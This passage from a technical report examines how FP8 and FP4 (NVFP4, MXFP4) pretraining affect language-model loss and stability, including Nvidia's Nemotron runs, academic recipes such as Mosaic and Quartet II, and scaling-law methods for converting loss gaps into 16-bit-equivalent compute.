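It is less clear how much of the trouble a better scale would fix. Mishra and colleagues found that rounding the scale up eliminated the problems they had seen with the standard's rule in an 843-million-parameter model. Anand and Su raised every scale by one power of two in their small network and saw no large effect on stability. The set-ups also differ importantly in what they round. Nvidia's recipe rounds only the inputs to the linear layers, and DeepSeek left normalization and attention in wider formats, whereas the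 Kempner team also rounded the layer normalization weights and the inputs to attention. The Kempner team's largest runs used 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 used almost 70,000 times as much. Since that much larger run succeeded in FP8, the failures are better evidence about particular ways of using 8-bit numbers than about 8-bit training in general.

### Earlier doubts and late failures

Before DeepSeek-V3, it was unclear whether FP8 was worth using. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024), from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, argued that restarts and extra searches for workable settings could take more time than the faster arithmetic saved. The experiments used MS-AMP, an FP8 software package, to train two small models. A 120-million-parameter model trained on a clean dataset learned as well in FP8 as in BF16. On a different dataset, a 124-million-parameter model had a higher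 loss in FP8 than in BF16, and the gap remained even after six times as many training steps.

Lee and colleagues also simulated formats between BF16 and FP8 by removing mantissa bits. A 7-billion-parameter model diverged within 5,000 steps with three or four mantissa bits. E4M3 also has three, yet Nvidia later trained a similar-sized model with it on 15 trillion tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Cutting off bits always moves a number towards zero, so the errors all go in the same direction, as they do with clamping. They also reduced the precision of each multiplication's output, which DeepSeek and Nvidia keep in a wider format.

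The paper's most quoted number is the 10% failure rate of its short BF16 runs. Of 188 such runs, 18 diverged, compared with none of 70 runs in TF32, which has three more mantissa bits. Su and colleagues later cited this rate as a result for FP8, but it shows that BF16, the usual baseline, can also be unstable.

Other failures appeared only after long periods of apparently normal training. The team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, switched an 8-billion-parameter run to FP8 late in pretraining. *Apertus* (2025) reports that throughput rose by 26% and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training then looked stable for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose further, and the team went back to its earlier format. In later work, the team made FP8 more stable by changing where the model normalizes its activations, which reduced the outliers.

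Running attention in FP8 can also harm quality in ways that a short test could miss. *Delta-Matching* (2026) reports tests on a 1.67-billion-parameter model that was being trained to handle longer texts. With a simple FP8 attention method, the loss gap from the 16-bit baseline passed 0.01 only after about 19,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, although some internal values had started to drift earlier. The paper's own method stayed close to the baseline.

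### Whether to discount FP8 operations

The evidence supports counting FP8 operations in full when the developer used fine-grained scaling and kept the sensitive parts of the model in wider formats. The loss gap is probably real but small. Weighting operations by bit length would count each FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation, which is far too low. In Nvidia's FP4 test, 36% more training made up for a gap of about one percentage point, and the FP8 gap is at most about a quarter of that. An analyst who wants 16-bit-equivalent compute could still make a small correction.

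This conclusion is weaker for FP8 attention and for methods with one scale per matrix, because they have less support from large matched runs. Researchers have also mostly compared models straight after pretraining, and Mishra and colleagues left fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for future work. A gap that is negligible in pretraining could conceivably matter more after those stages.

Failed runs could also bias the record. A company that abandons FP8 after a few weeks and finishes in BF16 has little reason to say so, and the Apertus team put its account in an appendix. One of the FP8 runs in *Delta-Matching* diverged, and the published curve comes from a rerun on the same data. Looking only at finished models would underestimate how often FP8 fails, even if the quality gap among those models were accurate.

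Failed training runs also add to the compute a project uses. If the Apertus team had to repeat all 300 billion tokens, the discarded FP8 training used about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. An estimate based on the project's total GPU-hours would include this compute, but one based on the finished model's parameters and tokens would not.

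## What FP4 pretraining costs in quality

A model trained in FP4 ends with a higher loss than the same model trained in BF16 or FP8. Where Nvidia trained both versions in full, the gap ranged from about 0.6% to slightly more than 1.5%, compared with 0.25% or less for FP8. These results depend on a training method that limits the damage from rounding, without which FP4 training failed in Nvidia's tests.

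### The NVFP4 recipe

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines the NVFP4 number format with four techniques. When Nvidia used none of them, a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged early in training. Nvidia also removed or weakened one technique at a time in a 12-billion-parameter model that was 3.43 trillion tokens into training, and the loss got worse in each case.

The simplest technique is to leave about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the model, where FP4 causes the largest errors in the weight gradients. The 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably with either its last four blocks (groups of layers) or its first two and last two in BF16, but not with only its first four. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept the first two and last eight of 62 blocks in BF16 as a precaution, though training was also stable with only the last four in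 BF16.

Random Hadamard transforms spread outliers over their neighbours. The software multiplies each group of 16 values by a matrix whose entries differ only in sign, so every output mixes all 16 inputs. A four-value version turns 16, 1, 1, 1 into 9.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, which is much easier to fit into FP4's narrow range. The software transforms both inputs of the multiplication, so the transforms cancel and the exact product stays the same:

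(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

For example, the row 16, 1, 1, 1 times the column 1, 2, 0, 1 is 19. The transform turns the column into 2, −1, 1, 0, and 9.5 × 2 − 7.5 + 7.5 + 0 is also 19.

The transform can create outliers too. It turns 4, 4, 4, 4 into 8, 0, 0, 0. Randomly flipping the signs of some inputs first makes this unlikely. If the second 4 becomes −4, the output is 4, 4, −4, 4. Nvidia uses the transform only in Wgrad, the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, using it in either of the other two multiplications raised the loss, perhaps because it added more rounding error than it removed.

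Nvidia uses two-dimensional scaling, with one scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights, so that each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. With one-dimensional blocks of 16, the two values could differ, because the chip requires blocks to run along the dimension it sums over and the backward pass transposes the weight matrix. A weight of 1 could be in a block whose largest weight is 6 in the forward pass, where the scale is 1 and the weight stays at 1. In the backward pass, its block's largest weight could be 15, which makes the scale 2.5 and rounds the weight to 1.25. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. The drawback of two-dimensional scaling is a coarser scale, shared by 256 weights instead of 16.

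The remaining technique, stochastic rounding, prevents small gradients from disappearing. Suppose a gradient is 0.2 after scaling. Rounding to the nearest FP4 value always gives 0, so the gradient has no effect. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. Individual results are less accurate, but the errors cancel over many steps. Nvidia uses stochastic rounding only on gradients. The 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when Nvidia used it on weights or activations.

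Tests on small models can miss the value of some of these choices. Changing the size of the Hadamard matrix or leaving out the random signs made no visible difference in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a 4 × 4 matrix raised the loss, and so did leaving out the random signs.

### The formats inside one FP4 run

Under this recipe, the embeddings, output head, normalization and attention calculations stay in BF16 or FP32. Nvidia made further exceptions for its production models, which combine a few attention layers with many Mamba layers, a cheaper way to carry information along a text. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists the formats for a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active:

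| Part of the model | Format | Nvidia's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers not listed below | NVFP4 | – |
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 | stability at scale |
| Attention projections | BF16 | the model has few attention layers |
| Mamba output projections | MXFP8 | many values round to zero in NVFP4 |
| Projections into and out of the experts' smaller working space | BF16 | almost no effect on training speed |
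| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | protects that ability |
| Embeddings | BF16 | – |

Some of these exceptions measurably improve the loss. For *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, Nvidia took a smaller model that had trained on 500 billion tokens and moved its attention projections and Mamba outputs into NVFP4, which worsened both training and validation loss. The quality of an FP4 run therefore depends partly on how much of it uses higher precision, and results from one mix of precisions may not apply to another.

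### The 12-billion-parameter test

In its longest test with a full comparison run, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP), once with the NVFP4 recipe and once in FP8. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, this earlier work simulated NVFP4 by rounding the inputs and multiplying them in BF16.

The learning rate was constant for the first 8 trillion tokens, and the NVFP4 model's validation loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's. Nvidia then gradually cut the learning rate by a factor of 100, as developers usually do near the end of training, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%. The gap to a BF16 model might be up to about 0.25 percentage points larger, since FP8 has a small gap relative to BF16.

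The benchmark scores show no such deficit overall.

| Average score | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Coding | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Mean of the five categories | 73.99 | 74.07 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the scores were almost identical, at 62.62 for FP8 and 62.58 for NVFP4. Coding was the exception, and NVFP4 scored lower on both tests. Nvidia suspects noise, because the score on one of them, MBPP+, dropped at the last checkpoint. But picking an earlier checkpoint for that reason would favour NVFP4 unless the FP8 checkpoint could be chosen the same way.

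### A newer recipe compared with BF16

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, with BF16 as the baseline and repeated runs. The team, from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and the software company Red Hat, trained two of Nvidia's model designs on 1 trillion tokens each. They compared Nvidia's 2025 recipe with a new one, Mosaic, which changes three of the four techniques but still keeps the last 15% of the network in BF16.

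Mosaic returns to one scale for every 16 weights. For the backward pass, it rounds the already rounded weights again, rather than the originals, to limit the mismatch with the forward pass. It also uses Hadamard transforms on both backward multiplications, in groups of 128 with signs that change during training.

For weights and activations, Mosaic adds a method called Four Over Six to handle the wide gap between FP4's two largest values, 4 and 6. The software tries scaling a block's largest value to 6 and to 4, then keeps the scale with the smaller error. Suppose a block contains 12 and 10. Dividing by the usual scale of 2 gives 6 and 5, but the 5 must round to 4 or 6, so the 10 ends up as 8 or 12. Dividing by 3 gives 4 and 3.33, and the 3.33 rounds to 3, so the 10 ends up as 9.

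For gradients, Mosaic replaces stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, a method from *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026). The software transforms the gradients, rounds them to the nearest FP4 value, and calculates how much the rounding shrank or stretched each block. If it shrank a block by 2%, the block's scale should grow by about 2%. The 8-bit scale can't represent such a small change, so the software rounds it up or down at random. This leaves one random choice per block instead of 16. *Quartet II* reports a mean squared error of 0.0094 for MS-EDEN on normally distributed numbers, compared with 0.0235 for stochastic rounding and 0.0090 for rounding to nearest.

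The table shows how much higher the final training loss was than with BF16. The figures for the 2025 recipe come from adding the reported improvement to Mosaic's upper limit. Noise is the largest difference between any two of three repeated runs with the 2025 recipe.

| Model | 2025 recipe | Mosaic | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, dense | about 1.4% | below 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | about 1.2% | below 0.81% | 0.06% |

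The gaps are more than ten times the noise, so FP4 does affect the loss. The difference between the recipes is smaller but also well above the noise.

Better rounding didn't remove the need for BF16 layers. When the team put all the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, the Mosaic run diverged after about 300 billion tokens. The researchers infer that the sensitive layers need values FP4 can't represent, however carefully the software rounds. Short tests can also lead to the wrong choice of recipe, because in their experiments weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

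### Studies from outside Nvidia

Nvidia, which sells the chips, ran or took part in most of the large FP4 tests. It has published unfavourable results, including the 1.5% gap and several failed runs, but outsiders have not repeated its tests at the same scale.

Early results from elsewhere were much worse. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports final losses of 2.17 in FP4 and 2.07 in BF16 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a gap of 4.8%. That method kept the gradients in BF16, so only one of the three multiplications could have run at FP4 speed.

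Later in 2025, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with the inputs of all three multiplications in NVFP4 (*FP4 All the Way*). The researchers work at the Technion and at Intel, which competes with Nvidia, and they simulated FP4 on Intel's Gaudi2 accelerators. On Wikipedia text, the FP4 model's perplexity was 6.50 and the BF16 model's was 6.29. Taking logarithms gives losses of 1.872 and 1.839, so the FP4 model's loss was 1.8% higher. Its average score on six benchmarks was 57.4, compared with 57.9 for the BF16 model.

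Chmiel and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Nvidia, also tested the design of NVFP4 on a 350-million-parameter model, and their results support it. Nvidia's choice of E4M3 was one of the two best of seven ways to store the block scale in 8 bits. Blocks shorter than 16 values brought little further benefit.

Panferov and colleagues at ISTA and Red Hat put all linear layers in NVFP4 and trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters on up to 38 billion tokens. In the larger tests, their full method, Quartet II, had a 15–25% smaller loss gap to BF16 than earlier NVFP4 recipes, including Nvidia's. They say the earlier recipes lose significant accuracy, while Nvidia calls its own results comparable to FP8. The measurements are compatible, and the descriptions differ because Nvidia puts more weight on benchmark scores, while Panferov and colleagues focus on the loss.

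The academic studies are too short to show whether a model can train entirely in FP4, because both stopped before the 300 billion tokens at which the 8-billion-parameter Mosaic run diverged. They are also not fully independent of Nvidia's work. Panferov and colleagues thank two Nvidia researchers for advice on their methods, and both researchers later worked on the Mosaic study with three of *Quartet II*'s four authors.

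### Switching to BF16 late in training

Developers can recover much of the lost quality by switching to a higher precision before training ends. Nvidia tested this on the 12-billion-parameter model by switching from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens. With both passes in BF16, the final loss matched that of the FP8 model. With only the forward pass in BF16, the loss gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. The forward pass takes a third of the operations, so switching only that pass moves about 18% × 1/3 = 6% of the run's arithmetic into BF16.

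A full switch takes more time. If FP4 makes a large model train 2.4 times as fast as BF16, a run that does its last 18% in BF16 takes 0.82 + 0.18 × 2.4 = 1.25 times as long as one that stays in FP4. It would still be nearly twice as fast as a run entirely in BF16. Switching for less than the last 1% of training adds almost no time. Nvidia found that this recovered much of the gap but not all, probably because the learning rate was by then too low to change the weights much.

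Chmiel and colleagues got a similar recovery by training their model on 20 billion more tokens with the backward pass in BF16 and the forward pass still in FP4. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell to 6.24, compared with 6.21 for a BF16 model trained on the same number of tokens, which reduced the loss gap from 1.8% to about 0.3%. They also restarted the learning rate at a higher value for this stage, which may explain some of the recovery. Nvidia, however, saw no improvement from switching only the backward pass.

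Chmiel and colleagues explain why rounding gradients should do more harm late in training. They approximate the expected change in loss from one training step as

−η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + σ² tr H)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient, H is the curvature of the loss, and σ is the standard deviation of the rounding noise in each gradient value. (The trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures along each weight.) The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The last term is the harm from noise, which doesn't shrink automatically as the gradient does. If the learning rate is the best one for that step, the expected improvement is

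‖g‖⁴ / (2(gᵀHg + σ² tr H))

Under some simplifying assumptions, extra noise does the most harm when the typical gradient value is √3 times the noise level σ. Chmiel and colleagues recommend switching to higher precision when the gradient-to-noise ratio falls below √3 and describe further progress in FP4 below that level as negligible, but their formula implies a more gradual decline. At the threshold, σ² tr H is one third of gᵀHg, so the step still achieves 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, of the improvement it would make without noise. In a 60-million-parameter model, switching to more precise gradients closed the loss gap, so the ratio may be a useful warning sign even if learning doesn't stop at √3.

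The theory covers only gradient noise, so it can't explain why Nvidia recovered most of its gap by changing the forward pass, where the weights and activations enter the calculation. Panferov and colleagues found that rounding only the forward pass or only the backward pass raised the loss in models of 30 to 200 million parameters. How much each pass adds to the loss probably depends on the training recipe, so a developer would have to test both before choosing which one to switch.

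### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

Nvidia has also used NVFP4 for entire production runs, this time with real 4-bit multiplication. Nemotron 3 Super trained on 25 trillion tokens, using about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a larger run, which trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that run used 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter test and twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. These runs show that developers can train large, capable models in FP4. They provide less evidence about the loss gap, because Nvidia didn't train BF16 versions for comparison.

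For Ultra, Nvidia instead copied the model at three points during training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the copy's training loss with that of the NVFP4 run.

| Branch started after | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

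Nvidia reports an average gap below 0.4% and calls the branches a proxy for high-precision training. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.5% for the 12-billion-parameter model or the 0.8–1.2% for Mosaic, because those tests compared models that had used different formats from the beginning. Each Ultra branch started from weights already trained in FP4 on trillions of tokens. It then had only 74 billion more tokens in which to recover, at most 1.5% of the number already used. A model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have reached better weights than the branch could.

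Two details suggest that the branches understate the gap. In the first two branches, the gap was larger at the end than at the beginning, so it may still have been growing when Nvidia stopped the BF16 copies. None of the branches covered the final period of falling learning rates, when the gap in the 12-billion-parameter test grew from less than 1% to more than 1.5%.

Ultra's loss began to diverge at around 16 trillion tokens, and the BF16 branch diverged too. The gap in the last branch shrank to 0.03% because both versions were getting worse, so it doesn't indicate a recovery. Nvidia stopped the divergence by going back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowering the learning rate earlier, and it cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

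Nvidia didn't find the cause of the divergence. Switching to BF16 didn't help, so FP4 rounding at that moment was probably not the whole problem, but this doesn't rule out damage from earlier FP4 training. Activations in Ultra's early layers began growing unusually after about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion, long before the last branch. In the small network Anand and Su studied, switching to a wider format shortly before a failure only delayed it, while switching earlier prevented it. Only a BF16 run that started well before the trouble began and continued past 16 trillion tokens could show whether Ultra would have diverged anyway.

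An earlier failure, at around 8 trillion tokens, had a clearer cause, which lay outside the FP4 multiplications. To save time, Nvidia had begun summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. The layers that predict several tokens ahead add very small gradients to that sum, and these were effectively lost because BF16 has a short mantissa. Training became stable again after Nvidia returned to an earlier checkpoint and went back to summing in FP32.

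Super trained stably, but by the end of training, 7% of its parameters had weight gradients of exactly zero. In a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia found about three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4 as with BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. A major cause was the two-dimensional scaling of weights. When a 16 × 16 square contains both large and small weights, the shared scale can round the small ones to zero, which then produces zeros in the gradients.

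It isn't clear whether these zeros harm the model. The BF16 version of Nano developed a similar number of zeros after much longer training, and their number fell back to normal in an NVFP4 run when Nvidia switched it to BF16. NVFP4 may therefore speed up a process that also occurs in BF16. But if the affected weights stop learning too early, the harm could grow in longer runs.

### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

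*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* suggests that the loss gap shrinks as models grow. The gap was below 1% for Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters, and below 0.6% for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters. The table lists these results with the other tests of models with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* | 7 billion | 100 billion | BF16 | 4.8% |
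| Chmiel and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | BF16 | 1.8% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.81% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 30 billion (3 billion active) | up to 1 trillion | BF16 | below 1% |
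| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 74 billion per branch | BF16 branch | 0.33–0.34%, excluding the diverging branch |

The gap shrinks as you read down most of the table, but the rows differ in recipe, architecture and the amount of FP4 as well as size. Better recipes probably account for much of the improvement at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under the same Mosaic recipe, the 30-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than the dense 8-billion-parameter one despite using fewer parameters per token, so the number of active parameters alone doesn't predict the gap. In *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization*, the gap was 2.4% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

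The best evidence that the gap shrinks is therefore Nvidia's pair of mixture-of-experts models, but two models aren't enough to project the gap for a run the size of Ultra. The complete BF16 runs in the Mosaic study used at most 4.8 × 10²² FLOP each, less than a hundredth of Ultra's total.

### Loss against benchmark scores

Nvidia argues that a loss gap of this size hardly matters because benchmark scores stay about the same. The scores rule out a large drop in ability but are too noisy to detect a small one, as in the FP8 comparisons. When Agrusa and colleagues repeated an NVFP4 run three times, MMLU-Pro scores varied by about 6% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 8-billion-parameter model, or about 3 points for each. If the 12-billion-parameter models varied as much, it was partly luck that they scored within 0.04 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. The coding deficit of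 nearly 3 points could also be noise, as Nvidia suspects.

Benchmarks couldn't reliably rank the two recipes either. Mosaic lowered the loss of both models, but the larger model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 45.0 to 47.1 while the smaller model's fell from 29.7 to 27.6. Panferov and colleagues also found no significant benchmark differences between FP4 methods whose losses clearly differed. When Nvidia switched Super to MXFP8 for 1.6 trillion tokens, the loss improved but the benchmark scores didn't.

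Part of the disagreement between training loss and benchmark scores may come from how Nvidia measures them. Training loss includes the rounding in the FP4 forward pass, but Nvidia ran the benchmarks for the 12-billion-parameter model in BF16, which removes that rounding. The rounding can matter, since a gap of about 0.27% appeared between Ultra's branches within the first 5 billion tokens after the switch, before the weights had much time to change. Running the finished model in BF16 rather than in FP4 would therefore avoid some of the error included in the training loss.

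The scores are reassuring for someone deciding whether to train in FP4, especially as the average over five categories was no lower in NVFP4 than in FP8. Loss is the better measure for estimating how much compute the rounding wasted. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.1% in loss, so a gap of 1% is easy to measure.

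## Converting a loss gap into 16-bit-equivalent compute

Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing a 1% gap in loss can take 50% more compute. The exact amount depends on how steeply loss falls, and published estimates of that slope differ enough to change whether FP4 appears to save anything on a small model.

### The conversion formula

Suppose that BF16 training with C operations reaches the loss

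L = E + kC^(−γ)

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and γ determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks. A low-precision run with the same raw count ends with a higher loss, L + Δ. Its 16-bit-equivalent compute is the smaller amount C′ that satisfies

E + kC′^(−γ) = L + Δ

Subtracting E from both equations and dividing one by the other removes k:

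C′/C = ((L − E)/(L − E + Δ))^(1/γ)

The best-known values for E and γ come from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced. They fitted loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, both fractions shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so γ = 0.34 × 0.28/0.62 = 0.154.

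For a run whose loss in BF16 would be 2.0, L − E is 0.31. If lower precision raises the loss by 1%, or 0.02, the run's 16-bit-equivalent compute is (0.31/0.33)^(1/0.154) = 0.67 of its raw count. Making up the gap would take 1/0.67, or 1.5 times the compute.

Other fits give different answers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed Chinchilla's data from a figure in the paper and refitted the same formula, getting E = 1.817, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give γ = 0.178. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, fitted a slightly different formula to their own small models, getting E = 1.35 and an overall exponent that works out to 0.077. The table applies all three fits to a BF16 loss of 2.0.

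| Loss gap | Chinchilla | Besiroglu and colleagues | Castro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.3% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 1.5% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

These fractions are calculated from the fits rather than measured, and none of the three teams published them. The loss gap in the first row is the upper limit for FP8 in the large comparisons, and the gap in the last row is about that of Nvidia's 2025 FP4 recipe.

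The Chinchilla and *Quartet* fits give similar results even though their values of E and γ are far apart, because the conversion depends on the slope that E and γ produce together. At a loss of 2.0, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 1.6% in the Chinchilla fit, 1.7% in the *Quartet* fit and 1.1% in the re-fit. A loss gap of 1.5% therefore cancels most of the gain from doubling compute in the first two fits and exceeds it in the re-fit.

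E and γ have to come from the same fit, and that fit should match the model's data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that fitted constants vary drastically with small differences in set-up, and cite the Chinchilla re-fit as an example. Their own fit can't be used here because its E of 2.76 is higher than the total loss of 2.0.

### The same gap costs more in a larger run

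The fraction also depends on how close the run's loss is to E. In the Chinchilla fit, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to about 10²³ FLOP, and reaching 1.9 takes 12.5 times as much. The table holds the gap at 1% and varies the loss.

| BF16 loss | Chinchilla | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

At a loss of 2.2, the two fits nearly agree. At 1.9, the re-fit gives little more than half of Chinchilla's fraction, because under the re-fit more compute could lower the loss by only 0.083, and a gap of 0.019 is a large part of that. Frontier runs use far more than 10²³ FLOP, so applying a fixed percentage gap to them gives a heavy discount that depends mostly on a guess about E. A 1% gap measured on a small model is therefore poor grounds for a discount on a large one, unless the gap stays at 1% as runs grow.

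### Net gain per chip-hour

A developer who switches from BF16 to FP4 gets more operations from each chip-hour, but each one is worth only a fraction of a BF16 operation. Multiplying the speedup by that fraction gives the net gain over BF16. Nvidia measured a 1.59x speedup on B200s with 8-billion-parameter models. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the MLPerf results suggested a speedup of about 2.4x on a GB200.

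| Loss gap | 1.59× speedup, Chinchilla | 1.59× speedup, re-fit | 2.4× speedup, Chinchilla | 2.4× speedup, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.40 | 1.32 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| 1.5% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 1.02 |

A figure below 1 means the developer would have got a better model from the same chip-hours by staying in BF16. With a speedup of 1.59, FP4 breaks even at a gap of 1.1% in the Chinchilla fit and 0.8% in the re-fit. At that speedup, Nvidia's 2025 recipe, with a gap of about 1.5%, would give less 16-bit-equivalent compute than BF16 on a small model, despite being faster. The larger speedup makes FP4 worthwhile in every row. However, the 405-billion-parameter columns are too favourable if the percentage gap doesn't shrink, because a model of that size would have a loss below 2.0.

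FP8 is also an alternative to FP4, and it was 1.33 times as fast as BF16 in the same Nvidia test. Even with a loss gap of 0.25%, FP8's net gain in the Chinchilla fit is 1.33 × 0.90 = 1.20. FP4 would need a gap below about 0.7% to beat that on the 8-billion-parameter models, or below about 0.4% if FP8 has no gap. No published FP4 recipe has clearly reached that on a model this small.

In Nvidia's test of a 12-billion-parameter model, switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training cut the loss gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, which raises the fraction from 0.55 to 0.81. If the forward pass takes a third of the time, the switch makes the run about 3.5% longer and lowers the speedup from 1.59 to 1.53. The net gain still rises from 0.87 to about 1.25. At least in the one model where Nvidia tried it, the switch therefore recovers most of the compute lost to FP4 and adds little training time.

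All of these products combine a speed and a gap from different experiments. Nvidia measured the speed with the last four layers in BF16, but it measured the 1.5% gap on a different model with the last eight of 52 blocks in BF16, so the two models had different shares of FP4 arithmetic.

The baselines differ too. The 12-billion-parameter test measured the gap relative to FP8, so the gap should be combined with FP4's speedup over FP8, which was 1.20 in the speed test. The net gain over FP8 is 0.55 × 1.20 = 0.66. Multiplying 0.55 by 1.59 instead and calling the result a gain over BF16 would include FP8's speedup over BF16 but omit FP8's own small gap.

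Benchmark scores are harder to reconcile with these numbers. If the 12-billion-parameter FP4 model got only 0.55 of the value of its compute, it should have performed like a model trained with little more than half as much, but its average score was the same as the FP8 model's. Noise in the scores may hide part of the difference. Nvidia also ran these tests in BF16, however, and to the extent that the loss gap comes from rounding in the forward pass, the weights are worth more than the fraction implies and the formula's result is closer to a lower limit.

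### MXFP4 against NVFP4

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more tokens in MXFP4 to match NVFP4's loss. This result directly measures the extra tokens needed to close a loss gap, so it doesn't depend on values of E and γ. Nvidia used the same recipe for both formats, except for a larger Hadamard matrix to match MXFP4's longer blocks.

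On this model, an MXFP4 operation was worth 1/1.36 = 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation. Blackwell chips have the same quoted speed in both formats, so 36% more operations also means 36% more chip time.

This result can test the conversion formula. The Chinchilla fit converts MXFP4's gap to BF16 of about 2.5% into a fraction of 0.38, and NVFP4's gap of 1.5% into 0.55, a ratio of 0.69. The re-fit gives 0.26 and 0.43, a ratio of 0.60. Both ratios are below the measured 0.74, so the formula overstates the compute lost to a gap here, and the re-fit overstates it more. The true disagreement is probably larger, because Nvidia added only tokens to a model that already had 125 per parameter. A developer who could also have enlarged the model would have needed less than 36% more compute.

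The measurement also gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed to close NVFP4's own gap. If making up one percentage point of loss takes 1.36 times as many tokens, making up 1.5 points takes 1.36^1.5 = 1.59 times as many. NVFP4 training would then be worth 0.63 of the same number of operations in BF16, and a speedup of 1.59 would offset the extra tokens almost exactly. The close match is a coincidence. Nvidia gives the gaps only as "around" 2.5% and 1.5%, and if the difference between them were 0.8 or 1.2 points, the fraction would be 0.56 or 0.68.

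Applying the result to other model sizes and longer runs would require a scaling law that includes precision, and several research groups have tried to produce one.

### Effective parameters

Kumar and colleagues assume that low precision acts like a smaller model. They trained 465 language models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and rounded the weights, the activations and the attention cache (stored results from earlier tokens) to between 3 and 12 bits. In their law, a model trained with P bits behaves like one with fewer parameters:

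N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P/γ_kv))

The three constants measure how sensitive the weights, activations and attention cache are to rounding. The loss then follows the Chinchilla formula with N_eff in place of N.

Under the law, a run with an N_eff of 0.8N reaches the same loss as a BF16 run with 0.8 times the parameters and the same number of tokens, which takes 0.8 times the operations. To convert a run to BF16-equivalent compute, we therefore multiply its raw operation count by N_eff/N, whatever the run's size.

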